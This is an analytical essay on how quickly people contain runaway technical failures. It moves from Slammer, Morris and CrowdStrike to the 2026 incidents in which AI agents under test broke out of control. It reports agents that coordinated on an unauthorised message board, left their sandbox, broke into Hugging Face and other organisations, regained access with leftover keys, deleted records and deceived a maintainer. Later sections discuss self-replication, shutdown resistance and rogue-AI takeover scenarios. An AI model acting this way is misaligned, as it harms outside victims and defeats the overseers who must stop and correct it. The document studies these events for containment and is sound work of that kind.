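Worms multiply, so a late response does far more damage than it did at Knight. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) measured one of the fastest worms in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*. They monitored traffic on several networks, including an otherwise unused one at the University of Wisconsin, where almost any sudden burst of traffic had to come from the worm. The number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, and within ten minutes Slammer had infected more than 90% of the vulnerable ones.

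Slammer spread fast because it was simple. The whole program was 376 bytes and fit into a single packet. Earlier worms contacted a computer and waited for a reply before trying to infect it, while Slammer sent copies of itself to random addresses as fast as the connection allowed. Code Red, a worm from 2001, took about 37 minutes to double the number of computers it had infected.

If Slammer started from one computer and kept doubling at its initial speed, somebody would have had to stop it within about 85 seconds to keep it below 1,000 infections. According to Moore and colleagues, many sites began to block its traffic within an hour. That was quick for a human response, but almost every vulnerable computer was already infected. An hour is more than 420 times Slammer's initial doubling time but less than twice Code Red's, so a worm growing at Code Red's pace would have roughly tripled in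 that time.

The blocking relieved the overloaded networks, but conditions for it were unusually good. Moore, Paxson and colleagues, in *Slammer Worm Dissection* (2003), note that Slammer's packets were easy to recognise and used a channel that carried little important traffic. If the worm had used the channel for ordinary web pages, blocking that channel might have done more harm than the worm.

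Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against such worms have to be automatic. Slower precautions could also have worked. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw about six months earlier, and administrators who had already installed it didn't need to react to the worm.

Slammer stopped spreading because it had few computers left to infect and its own traffic was clogging the networks, which hardly counts as people containing it. It disrupted flights, cash machines and the data-entry terminals of the 911 emergency service in Bellevue, Washington. The harm was limited because the worm carried no code for destroying data, rather than because of how people responded.

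In 1988, the Morris worm infected up to 6,000 computers within hours, and university experts eradicated it at most sites within two days, according to *Computer Security* (1989), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The worm took up computing and staff time but did no permanent damage. However, GAO warned that a few changes to the program could have caused widespread damage.

Dvorsky estimates the cost at $10,000 to $100,000, which seems too low. Even the higher figure is less than $17 per infected computer, and experts spent up to two days on the cleanup.

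### Why repair takes longer than stopping

In July 2024, CrowdStrike reversed a faulty software update after 78 minutes, but needed more than a week to repair the damage. The company sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that CrowdStrike released the routine update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July to gather information about possible new attack techniques. Its checks had missed an error in the update. On computers that received it, the security software tried to read memory it had no permission to use, and Windows crashed. SiliconANGLE (2024) quotes CrowdStrike's statement that it reversed the update at 05:27 UTC.

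By then the update had affected 8.5 million Windows devices and disrupted airlines, banks, media companies and healthcare, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* (2024). Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it but couldn't restart those that had already crashed. People had to repair many of these one at a time.

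CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of the company's Windows sensors, the part of its software that runs on each computer, were online by the afternoon of 24 July. The figure reached about 99% on 29 July, which is within normal weekly variation. These percentages compare all Windows sensors with the week before, so they don't show what share of the crashed computers had recovered. Still, the number of sensors online took nearly 11 days to return to normal, about 200 times as long as it took to stop the update.

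The harm from a faulty update depends on how long it spreads and how long repairs take. If each of the 8.5 million computers stayed down for two days on average, the accident caused 17 million computer-days of downtime. Stopping the update after 39 minutes instead of 78 would have halved that total, assuming it reached computers at a steady rate. Repairing each computer in one day instead of two would also have halved it. If the company had first released the update to 1% of the computers and spotted the crashes before going further, about 85,000 computers would have failed instead of 8.5 million.

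The Flash Crash also took longer to repair than to stop. The trading pause lasted five seconds, but the exchanges were still cancelling some options trades the next day. Cancelling a trade is an unusually easy repair, since the exchanges can change a record and return the money. Responders can't reverse damage to power equipment or the deaths of patients this way, however quickly they stop the accident.

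### Whether accidents that never adapted are a fair test

None of these six processes changed its behaviour in response to what people did. Power Peg sent the same kind of orders whether or not anyone was watching. Slammer kept using the channel that administrators were blocking. People could make mistakes, as Knight's staff did, without the faulty system learning from them. AI agents can work around obstacles, so they may take far longer to stop than these processes did.

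Even a program with no intelligence could make the response much harder. Moore and colleagues describe a worm that would spread like Slammer but go dormant after ten minutes. People might need hours or days to identify the attack, and they might never find many of the infected computers. Slammer was easier to detect because it kept sending traffic long after it had infected nearly everything it could. A simple timer would have removed that clue and left tens of thousands of compromised computers ready for later use.

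The objection is strong for stopping a process and finding every trace of it, but weaker for how long institutions take to notice a problem and make a decision, which the old cases still show. Knight's staff faced a fault inside their own company, could see the positions growing, and had strong financial reasons to act, yet they took 45 minutes. CrowdStrike controlled the faulty update and needed 78 minutes. An opponent that adapts is unlikely to make people decide any faster, so these delays are a reasonable warning to anyone who plans to rely on human intervention.

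They are not fixed limits, though. Knight's monitoring was poor even by the standards of 2012, and a company that has rehearsed when to disconnect should do better. The six cases are also famous because they went badly, and failures caught within seconds rarely make the news, so the cases can't show how often people contain accidents. Society's recovery from all six isn't very reassuring either, because nobody would compile such a list after an accident that ended civilisation.

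## What the AI agent incidents of 2026 show about containment

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 looked for ways around the controls that blocked them. This makes the break-in a harder test of Dvorsky's claim than the accidents of 1988 to 2024. OpenAI and Hugging Face have both published unusually exact times for the break-in.

### Eleven days from the first action to an explanation

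OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure its models' full capabilities on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The agents left their test environment and searched other companies' systems for information about the test.

| Date in July 2026 | Event | Time since the first recovered action |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | First action that Hugging Face could recover, at 02:28 UTC | 0 |
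| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems | About 2 days |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts the agents' network access; last recovered action at 14:14 UTC | 4.5 days |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible | 7 days |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI prompts an investigation | 10 days |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face | 11 days |
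| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its part | 12 days |

The times of the first and last actions come from Hugging Face's reconstruction, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the same document by the security firm noze, adds that the last action came after the security team had cut access. The later dates come from OpenAI's technical report, which also states that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

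Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' side of the incident for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. More than 50 agents found the board within a few hours of the first message, so the number of agents on it doubled between five and six times. The number then grew more slowly, increasing a further 24-fold over about five days, and this growth partly followed OpenAI's launches of new batches of agents.

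The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. According to OpenAI, they went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. They took passwords and keys and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym and a related test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Forlini (2026) adds that the agents got into four accounts on four other services.

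The biggest known burden was the repair. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, reports that Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. The agents had scattered test code across the servers, and responders couldn't tell it from malware designed to hide on a machine. As with the CrowdStrike update, stopping the process was a small part of the work.

### The warnings from May to July

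OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and other agents going online without permission. That was about 46 days before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems.

On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and to the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the run.

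The agents then became so active that they knocked out a piece of shared software late on 4 July. The next day responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. The responders took it offline, removed credentials and blocked the route they knew about. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and by 8 July the agents had found another route to the internet and built a new message board.

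According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered that agents were communicating with one another. OpenAI had detected signs of trouble, but the people who could have stopped the tests didn't understand them. Knight Capital's staff had also missed a warning, but OpenAI's staff investigated twice and still let the tests continue or restart.

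OpenAI's monitoring of its agents did not reveal that they had attacked another company. The alert that finally exposed them on 19 July was about their later activity on OpenAI's own systems, where they gained administrator access to a research cluster and, according to Axios, read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI's investigators connected the agents with the Hugging Face break-in only after finding Hugging Face credentials among the material the agents had collected. Hugging Face might have identified OpenAI anyway, since its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

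Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that the monitoring was inadequate. OpenAI accepts that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. It also maintains that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. That is plausible, since OpenAI had deliberately weakened the safeguards for the test. However, this is the company's own assessment, and the METR and Redwood investigation did not include checking OpenAI's report.

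Hugging Face noticed the intrusion sooner, though it too missed early signs. SANS reports that the agents' first probes each looked too minor to trigger an escalation. According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security tools picked up signals, but nobody combined them in time or raised their priority. The most damaging phase also happened on a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

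AI helped the defenders, which bears on the objection that AI speeds up responses as well as accidents. An AI system that sorts security alerts helped Hugging Face discover the intrusion. The company's staff then used AI to analyse the records in hours instead of days, although they lost time at the start because commercial models refused to process real attack data and they had to switch to a model they could run on their own computers. But AI did not lead anyone to raise the alarm before the agents had administrator access.

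### What stopped the agents

The agents' activity was already slowing when Hugging Face cut it off. Dividing noze's daily counts by the hours covered shows that the rate roughly halved each day, from about 320 actions an hour on 11 July to 162 on 12 July and 79 on 13 July, up to the last action. Wijk and colleagues explain that by the morning of 12 July many agents had reached the end of their runs, including all the main coordinators they identified. The agents had also found little that helped them with the test.

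The number of actions is a poor measure of danger, though. On 12 July the agents took half as many actions as the day before, but their access to Hugging Face's systems was still expanding. A few agents with administrator access could have done more harm than hundreds that were still trying to get in.

They made little use of that access. Forlini quotes Adrien Carreira, one of the Hugging Face employees who reconstructed the attack, as saying that every destructive command the agents sent to the company's cloud systems was a simulation. He thought the agents were finding out what they could do rather than trying to break things. The harm stayed small partly because the agents were looking for information about a test. An agent whose task gave it a reason to delete records might have deleted them.

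By the four tests of containment, the incident ended well, but slowly:

- **Growth.** The attack on Hugging Face stopped on 13 July. Activity inside OpenAI continued until 19 July, and OpenAI began shutting down the tests after that day's alert.
- **Extent.** By 23 July OpenAI had reported all work with the responsible family of models shut down, but on 29 July it found and stopped another version that was still in use.
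- **Cause.** Hugging Face closed the routes into its systems and replaced the stolen credentials. OpenAI removed the shared software and locked away the main model.
- **Recovery.** Both companies recovered, and society was never at risk.

The most worrying result is that closing the known route did not stop the agents. OpenAI closed it on 5 July, and they found another within three days. Then, on 19 July, agents running on a different model discovered a key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. The key had an effect similar to that of the hidden, dormant copy of an AI system in Gruetzemacher's scenario, although nobody had hidden such a copy here. Closing the hole an ordinary worm uses is usually enough to stop it spreading, but OpenAI had to stop the agents themselves and remove what they had left for others to find.

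### Longer delays in other incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own records, where it found the three break-ins by its models, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company reviewed more than 141,000 test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026).

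The earliest of these incidents dates from April. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, Anthropic began its review on 23 July, suspended all its cybersecurity tests that day, identified the three incidents by 24 July and notified the organisations on 27 July. So it took about three months to discover the earliest incident and three more days to tell the victims. Two of the three organisations had not noticed anything themselves, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026).

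Some of Anthropic's cases did more direct damage than the one at Hugging Face. Hindustan Times reports that one model mistook a real business for its similarly named fictional target, then downloaded user data and deleted records. Another uploaded a malicious software package that real systems installed. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident, in which a model read a person's private information after trying and failing to abort.

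The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) contained its incident much more quickly, within about an hour of discovering it. AISI had run a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, quotes AISI's finding that the attempts, made between 25 and 28 July, were unsuccessful and caused no known harm.

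AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, Scientific American reports, so they had not broken out of anything. In the clearest case of apparent deception, an agent tried to get a software maintainer to accept its code, and the maintainer rejected it. That was effective containment, but it depended on the judgement of someone outside the institute rather than on any control over the agent.

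TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* lists longer delays and attributes them to the developers. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one of its agents got into the Medicare portal. Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and it went unnoticed for 72 days.

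| Incident | First known action | Delay before the developer or tester noticed | Delay before notification or disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 9 July | 10 days to the alert, 11 to the link | 11 days to OpenAI's notice to Hugging Face |
| Anthropic and three organisations | April | About 3 months for the earliest | About 3 months for the earliest |
| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | Date unclear | Unknown | 84 days |
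| Google and three companies | May | Unknown | About 4 months to confirmation |
| Anthropic and the Philadelphia police | 18 July | 72 days | Unknown |
| AISI's tests | 25 July | 11 days at most | 11 days at most |

The figures for AISI are upper limits, because its report was public by 5 August. The notification delays for OpenAI and Google don't measure how long detection took, since a company may know about an incident for weeks before telling anyone.

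### Small harms and late detection

These incidents support Dvorsky's claim that people can contain early AI accidents, at least with agents as capable as those of mid-2026. People stopped the agents even though they could adapt, work together and get into well-defended companies. None of the incidents came close to severe or irreversible harm, so nobody has yet shown that people can contain a severe accident caused by such agents. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has forecast a far more capable swarm within 6 to 12 months, and containing today's agents wouldn't show whether people could stop that swarm.

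The harm from the incidents ended far below the threshold at which society couldn't recover, so "just barely" doesn't describe them well. In several cases, however, the response had little to do with limiting the harm. Anthropic's earliest incident was over long before the company found it, so the harm depended on what the agent had tried to do and what it had been able to reach. Like the example of the deleted hospital records, that incident is little evidence of whether people can stop an accident that keeps growing.

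The incidents also count against Dvorsky's idea that people will lose because the machine is too fast. The agents at Hugging Face averaged one recovered action every 22 seconds, and most of those actions failed. That pace is exhausting for a human investigator, but a person could have stopped the test at any time in the weeks between the first warning and the break-in. OpenAI didn't stop it in time because it didn't understand what it was seeing.

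Almost all of the response time went to detection. If the incident began on 9 July, OpenAI took ten days to notice the problem and about one more to begin shutting everything down. Anthropic took about three months to notice its problem, then suspended its tests on the first day of its review. AISI needed an hour to respond after discovery. If the harm from an accident doubled every day, ten days of undetected growth would multiply it by 1,024, while an extra hour to stop it would add only about 3%. A better off switch would have made little difference in these cases, but an alarm that people understood could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

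These failures happened in tests where developers had removed safeguards that they use in public products. A company running an ordinary customer service agent might detect misbehaviour much sooner, so there is good reason not to apply a three-month delay to all AI systems. But developers test their most capable models before release, often with the fewest safeguards, so a dangerous new ability may well appear first in a test. Staff are also supposed to watch tests closely. If the people who designed these tests missed intrusions for months, it is hard to be confident that businesses would quickly notice misbehaviour by agents they run in the background.

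### The 59 incidents in Manifold's ledger

Long delays in disclosure appear to be common. IT Brew reports that the median time from an agent's first harmful action to the company's disclosure was 70 days for the 59 incidents in Manifold Security's ledger as of 30 October 2026. OpenAI's disclosure of its part in the Hugging Face incident was one of the faster ones, at 12 days.

The ledger's median measures the time to disclosure, not detection. Anthropic published its incidents six days after finding them, so nearly all the delay came from not noticing them. In other cases, a company may have noticed at once and spent two months investigating or taking legal advice. The median doesn't distinguish delays in noticing an incident from delays in publishing it, which need different remedies.

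It probably also understates the delay. An incident that began on 1 September 2026 could be in the October ledger only if the company disclosed it within 59 days, so slower disclosures from that month are missing. Incidents that nobody discovers or that companies keep secret never appear. But companies may be more willing to publish incidents that investigators found interesting or difficult, and those could take longer than usual.

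Manifold sells AI security, so it has a commercial reason to find many incidents, and its total depends heavily on what it counts. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, according to Hindustan Times. That is about 339 in one month, nearly six times Manifold's total for 15 months. The two organisations must be using very different thresholds, so neither number is a reliable measure of how often agents do harm.

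The disclosures leave out much of what an outsider would need to check them. Only 24% of the incidents in the ledger came with a full account of the root cause, and 12% with the exact model and version. Without those details, people who run a similar agent can't tell whether they have the same problem, and outsiders can't easily judge whether the company has removed the cause or only the symptom it noticed.

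### Guidance written for developers

The US government responded in mid-October 2026 with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary guidance for organisations that train or test advanced agents. It comes from the federal standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA). The guidance calls these agents "super intelligence", a term it applies to today's most advanced systems and not only to AI that far exceeds people at almost everything.

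The guidance defines a control incident as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take, and so compromise the limits or oversight their operator imposed. An attacker's instructions count, so if an agent obeys a command that a criminal hid in a web page, the resulting harm is not a control incident. This roughly follows the distinction between an accident and an attack, although a control incident need not harm anyone.

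The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that creates a foreseeable risk of a control incident without becoming one. A case that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November is probably an example. According to Hindustan Times, an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing e-mail to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. Counting near-misses is useful because they reveal weaknesses before any damage is done. The message board that OpenAI's staff saw in May would have been a good near-miss to report to whoever could stop the tests.

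The ten practices fall into five stages:

1. **Prepare.** Limit what agents can reach, decide on responses in advance and rehearse them.
2. **Detect.** Monitor for unexpected activity and protect the monitoring itself.
3. **Respond.** Preserve evidence and shut the activity down.
4. **Recover.** Check and strengthen containment before agents resume work.
5. **Report.** Work with affected parties, notify the government and inform the public.

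Some of this advice applies directly to OpenAI's mistakes. If OpenAI had agreed beforehand which signs require a shutdown, it would not have left the decision of 27 June to the judgement of on-call staff. The guidance recommends written criteria for severity, planned responses to particular scenarios and automatic enforcement. Its recovery stage addresses the restart on 7 July, when OpenAI had closed one route without establishing that the agents had no other. It is too early to say whether developers will follow these practices or whether the practices work.

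In TechRadar, the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga objects that the guidance neglects the victims. By the article's count, about half of roughly 30 incidents disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta reached an outside party. None of those victims was training or testing an advanced agent at the time, so they fall outside the guidance's main audience. Hugging Face and Services Australia, for example, had to deal with someone else's agents.

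The objection is partly unfair, because the guidance tells developers to coordinate with affected parties and to set up channels through which outsiders can report incidents. But that help depends on the developer knowing about the incident, and developers did worst at detection. Mitiga's executive points out that many organisations keep security logs for only 90 days. After the 84-day delay in the Medicare case, an agency with that policy would have had six days left to save the records of the first action. After Google's four-month delay, the records would have been gone for about a month. A victim without those records can't establish how far the agent got, so the incident may never pass the test of extent.

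He also sells a service to the people he says the government has neglected, but they can follow his advice without buying it. Potential victims can keep logs for longer, store them where an agent can't alter them, and cancel an agent's credentials as well as stopping its program, all of which would help even if the developer never contacted them.

### The outages of November 2026

People also need to recognise when AI is not the cause. In November 2026, disruptions hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and the bank JPMorgan Chase. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that Markwayne Mullin, the US homeland security secretary, fed speculation by telling Fox News that an unnamed technology contact suspected superintelligence. Mullin himself was 98% certain that the disruptions were not cyberattacks and described them as unrelated.

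Investigators and the companies traced the FAA's disruption to the installation of a router, JPMorgan's to a software bug and Microsoft's to a shortage of network capacity. Neither officials nor the companies have reported evidence of malicious AI activity.

The rumour was understandable, because several companies had learned that summer that AI agents had been in their systems months earlier. But it could still have done harm. Responders who suspect an AI agent will isolate networks, cancel credentials and perhaps shut down useful AI systems, and none of these steps would fix a badly installed router.

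## When an AI system could no longer be stopped

OpenAI could stop the agents that had broken into Hugging Face because their models ran on computers that it controlled. Containment would be much harder if an AI system could keep running after its developer had tried to switch it off. The case for expecting such a system rests on four premises:

1. The system can run outside its developer's machines.
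2. It can spread or return faster than people remove it.
3. People depend on what they would have to switch off.
4. Institutions cannot agree to act in time.

Each premise needs its own evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that the same is true of every step in an AI catastrophe scenario, and that blocking an essential step reduces the risk from that scenario. If the four premises were independent and each had an even chance of being true, all four would hold only about 6% of the time. They are probably not independent, since a system that is good at breaking into computers would also be good at getting back in, so the chance of all four holding would be higher than 6% even if each still had an even chance.

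Some dangerous systems wouldn't need all four. An AI system that never left its developer's data centre could still be impossible to switch off if hospitals and power companies could no longer work without it.

### Running outside the developer's machines

Some AI models already can't be stopped. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anybody with suitable hardware can run a copy that the developer can't recall. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that criminals often combine open models with "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that use AI agents to automate stages of a computer break-in. The security firm Infrawatch has found such frameworks on 8,105 machines. The frameworks began as tools for legitimate security testing, so some of those machines may belong to legitimate testers. In all these cases,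 however, a person chose to install the software.

It is harder for an AI system to set itself up on new machines without human help. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published in November 2024, Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes of METR analysed AI agents that acquire money and computing power, copy themselves and evade attempts to shut them down. They found no decisive barrier to such agents reaching a large scale. They were analysing what future agents might do, and wrote well before the incidents of 2026.

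The British institute AISI has tested some of the necessary skills. In late 2025 it reported that two leading models succeeded in more than 60% of its self-replication tests, compared with about 5% for the models of 2023. It also reported that no model had tried to replicate spontaneously, and it thought an attempt was unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. If an escape required five steps in a row, even a model that managed each one 60% of the time would complete all five only about 8% of the time, though an agent that could retry unnoticed would do better. The results also predate the agents that ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, but running code there is much easier than moving a whole model there and keeping it running.

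Hardware is the main reason to doubt that a leading model could keep running on computers outside its developer's control. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. A server with eight of the best AI chips can hold all of it in working memory, while a home computer with 16 gigabytes of memory can hold less than 2%. The model could in principle be split across many home computers, but they would have to exchange data for every word it produced, which would be very slow over ordinary internet connections. Gruetzemacher's scenario of weights hidden across consumer devices is therefore more plausible as a way to store the model than as a way to run it.

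A rogue system would benefit from access to data centres, which are few, expensive and visible to the companies that run them. Those companies can cut off a rogue system if they can identify which of their customers it is. IAPS's *Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents* proposes an exchange through which model and cloud providers would jointly detect malicious agents where they originate and disrupt them. Cutting off access works less well against smaller models, which need less hardware and keep improving, or against systems that use stolen accounts at many providers.

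### Spreading or returning faster than people remove it

Dario Amodei made the best-known recent forecast of an AI system that people couldn't remove. His September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* considered a swarm of agents that behaved like those at Hugging Face but was more capable. IBTimes UK quotes his warning that, 6 to 12 months later, such a swarm might be able to take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (a network of hijacked computers under common control). He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

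The period he named runs from March to September 2027, so it is too early to call the forecast right or wrong. He also wrote about what a swarm could be capable of, and a swarm with that capability might never use it. For the forecast to come true in practice, several things would have to happen:

- Agents would have to improve a great deal within a year.
- A developer would have to lose control of them again, despite the lessons of July.
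- The agents would have to find weaknesses in many different kinds of computer.
- Defenders would have to fail to repair those weaknesses at a similar pace.

IBTimes UK reports that cybersecurity experts doubt the scenario because the internet consists of many separate systems and an AI botnet would need a lot of resources. Amodei's forecast is worrying even if it isn't literally true, because disrupting a few widely used providers could affect banking, aviation and cloud services at once.

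Even if the forecast came true, society might recover from the damage. Hundreds of billions of dollars is less than 1% of what the world produces in a year, so by that measure the botnet would do severe harm but fall far short of an unrecoverable loss. The word "persistent" in the forecast matters more than the dollar figure, because an accident that people can't remove fails the tests of growth and cause, however little damage it does at first.

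How hard the agents would be to stop also depends on where they run. If the models stayed in a data centre and directed the hijacked computers from there, closing the data centre would leave behind many simple programs. These could keep spreading, as Slammer did, but would stop inventing ways around the defence. If the models ran on the hijacked computers themselves, no single shutdown would end that inventing.

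Responders have to delete copies of the system faster than it makes new ones, and they have to delete nearly all of them. Suppose they delete 99% of the copies and then stop, and the remaining 1% doubles every day. The system returns to its former size in less than a week. If they delete 99.99%, it takes about two weeks. Even very thorough deletion therefore delays the system's recovery by only days, unless people also close the openings through which it spreads.

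Defenders have some advantages. The attack tools now in use trade stealth for speed, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026). It cites Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, which expects the tools to trigger decoys that no legitimate user would touch. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, emphasises that these tools change the speed and scale of attacks but not the techniques used or the vulnerabilities exploited. Patching software and limiting what each account can reach therefore makes a company harder for both AI agents and people to enter.

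The noise may not last, because it reflects what today's attackers prefer. An agent with a reason to stay hidden could work more slowly. Agents have also weakened the systems that monitor them, according to TechRadar, so defenders can't count on finding the traces.

Defenders can use AI too, and they can run it openly. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, points out that a rogue AI might have to find computing power on scattered devices while overcoming their defences, whereas defenders could fill whole data centres with AI built to hunt it. This is a strong argument if the rogue system has only stolen, second-rate hardware, but AI defence isn't ready yet. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre believes that AI defence will in time be the best answer to AI-driven attacks, and that organisations should put basic security first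 while it matures.

### Depending on what would have to go off

An off-switch may exist and still not be enough to contain an AI system. Sienicki and Sienicki connect this off-switch problem with distributed systems, human dependence and detection. A system with copies in many places has no single switch, and people hesitate to shut down a service they need. They also won't shut a system down over a problem they haven't noticed, and detection was the main difficulty in 2026.

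The system might also resist being switched off. An AI system that pursues a goal is usually more likely to achieve it if it stays on, so avoiding shutdown could be useful whatever the goal is, even if the system doesn't fear death or dislike people. Sienicki and Sienicki accept this argument only conditionally, because whether a system resists depends on how people built it and on the limits around it. A model that treats an instruction to stop as part of its task doesn't have this reason to resist.

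Dependence can make an AI system hard to stop even if the system doesn't resist. Suppose a hospital network uses one AI system to schedule operations, order drugs and assign beds, and has let go of the staff who used to do this work. If the system begins to make dangerous errors, the administrators can turn it off immediately, but they would then have no way to run the hospitals until they found people to replace it. They may reasonably leave the faulty system running while they look.

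Dependence differs from the other premises because people can reduce it well before any accident. A hospital that practises running on paper for a day each year can still switch off its AI system. But this practice costs money every year and helps only in an emergency, so competing organisations have a reason to skip it. Dependence also builds up through many small decisions, and no single decision seems to remove the ability to switch the system off.

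### RAND's three last resorts

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) asked what the United States could do if it could no longer switch off an AI system that posed an imminent and catastrophic threat. He assumed that the system had spread around the world, or was about to, and could survive without people to maintain it. He then examined three measures with global reach that one country could take quickly: an electromagnetic pulse, an internet shutdown, and AI tools to fight the rogue system.

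The pulse would come from nuclear warheads detonated in space, which can damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer doubts that it would work. Ordinary buildings weaken the pulse, and large data centres, which would be the main targets, may be especially well shielded. A strong pulse also covers a fairly small area, about 100,000 square kilometres for each warhead. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so reaching a tenth of it would take:

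15,000,000 km² ÷ 100,000 km² ≈ 150 detonations

The pulses could destroy power grids that people need to survive and to keep fighting the AI. An AI with shielded machines or backups might recover before people did. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the detonations for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate.

The purpose of shutting down the internet would be to stop the AI from copying itself and coordinating its copies. Vermeer considered disrupting the system that routes traffic, disrupting the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, and physically disconnecting major hubs. The internet's redundancy makes all three difficult. Routing depends on many large network companies, most of them probably outside the United States. The naming system looks easier to disrupt, since nine of the twelve organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters in the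 United States. But stored copies of the directory would keep most of it working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physical disconnection is difficult because there are more than a thousand hubs and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links.

A successful shutdown would disrupt finance, emergency services, traffic control and the control systems of factories and utilities. It would stop the AI from spreading, but people would still have to remove it from every infected machine and organise that work without the internet. Of the four tests of containment, even a perfect shutdown would meet the one for growth but leave those for extent and cause unresolved.

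The AI tools come in two kinds. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto computers and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. "Hunter/killer AI" would search for the rogue AI and delete it. Both would do less damage to infrastructure than the other measures, but they could escape control themselves. Vermeer suspects a direct trade-off between how well people can control a hunter/killer AI and how well it can fight a rogue AI that has no such limits. Access to far more computing power might make up for the limits.

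Vermeer concludes that the existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable or effective against a rogue AI that has already spread worldwide. He thinks the AI tools are more promising but highly speculative. He wants countries to plan together beforehand, because acting alone at short notice is risky and probably insufficient. He places the most weight on preventing the situation.

The study is strong evidence that nobody should count on a last resort. It is weaker evidence about how likely people are to need one, because Vermeer began with a system that had already beaten every ordinary defence. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre or isolating part of a network, and he notes that these would probably be better wherever people can identify specific targets. Those are the measures that would matter most in the early hours of an accident,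 while the system still runs in a few known places.

The essay *hardening against ai takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a more optimistic RAND paper, whose authors think that practical safeguards could protect critical infrastructure even from an artificial superintelligence. Defenders would try to stop the AI at the power station it attacks instead of confining it where it was made. If that worked, a system could remain uncontained for years and do only limited harm. The two RAND positions are compatible, since guarding the most important targets could be feasible even if cleaning every computer in the world is not.

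### Agreeing to act in time

An international response needs agreement on what is happening, which can take time. RAND has run exercises in which participants play the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that participants needed above all to know who was behind the attack before they could shape an international response. They learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible only in the second turn, about a week later in game time. A process that doubles every day grows 128-fold in a week. The scenario's designers chose the one-week delay, so it isn't a measurement, but it is hardly pessimistic, since OpenAI took 11 days to connect its own agents with the attack on Hugging Face.

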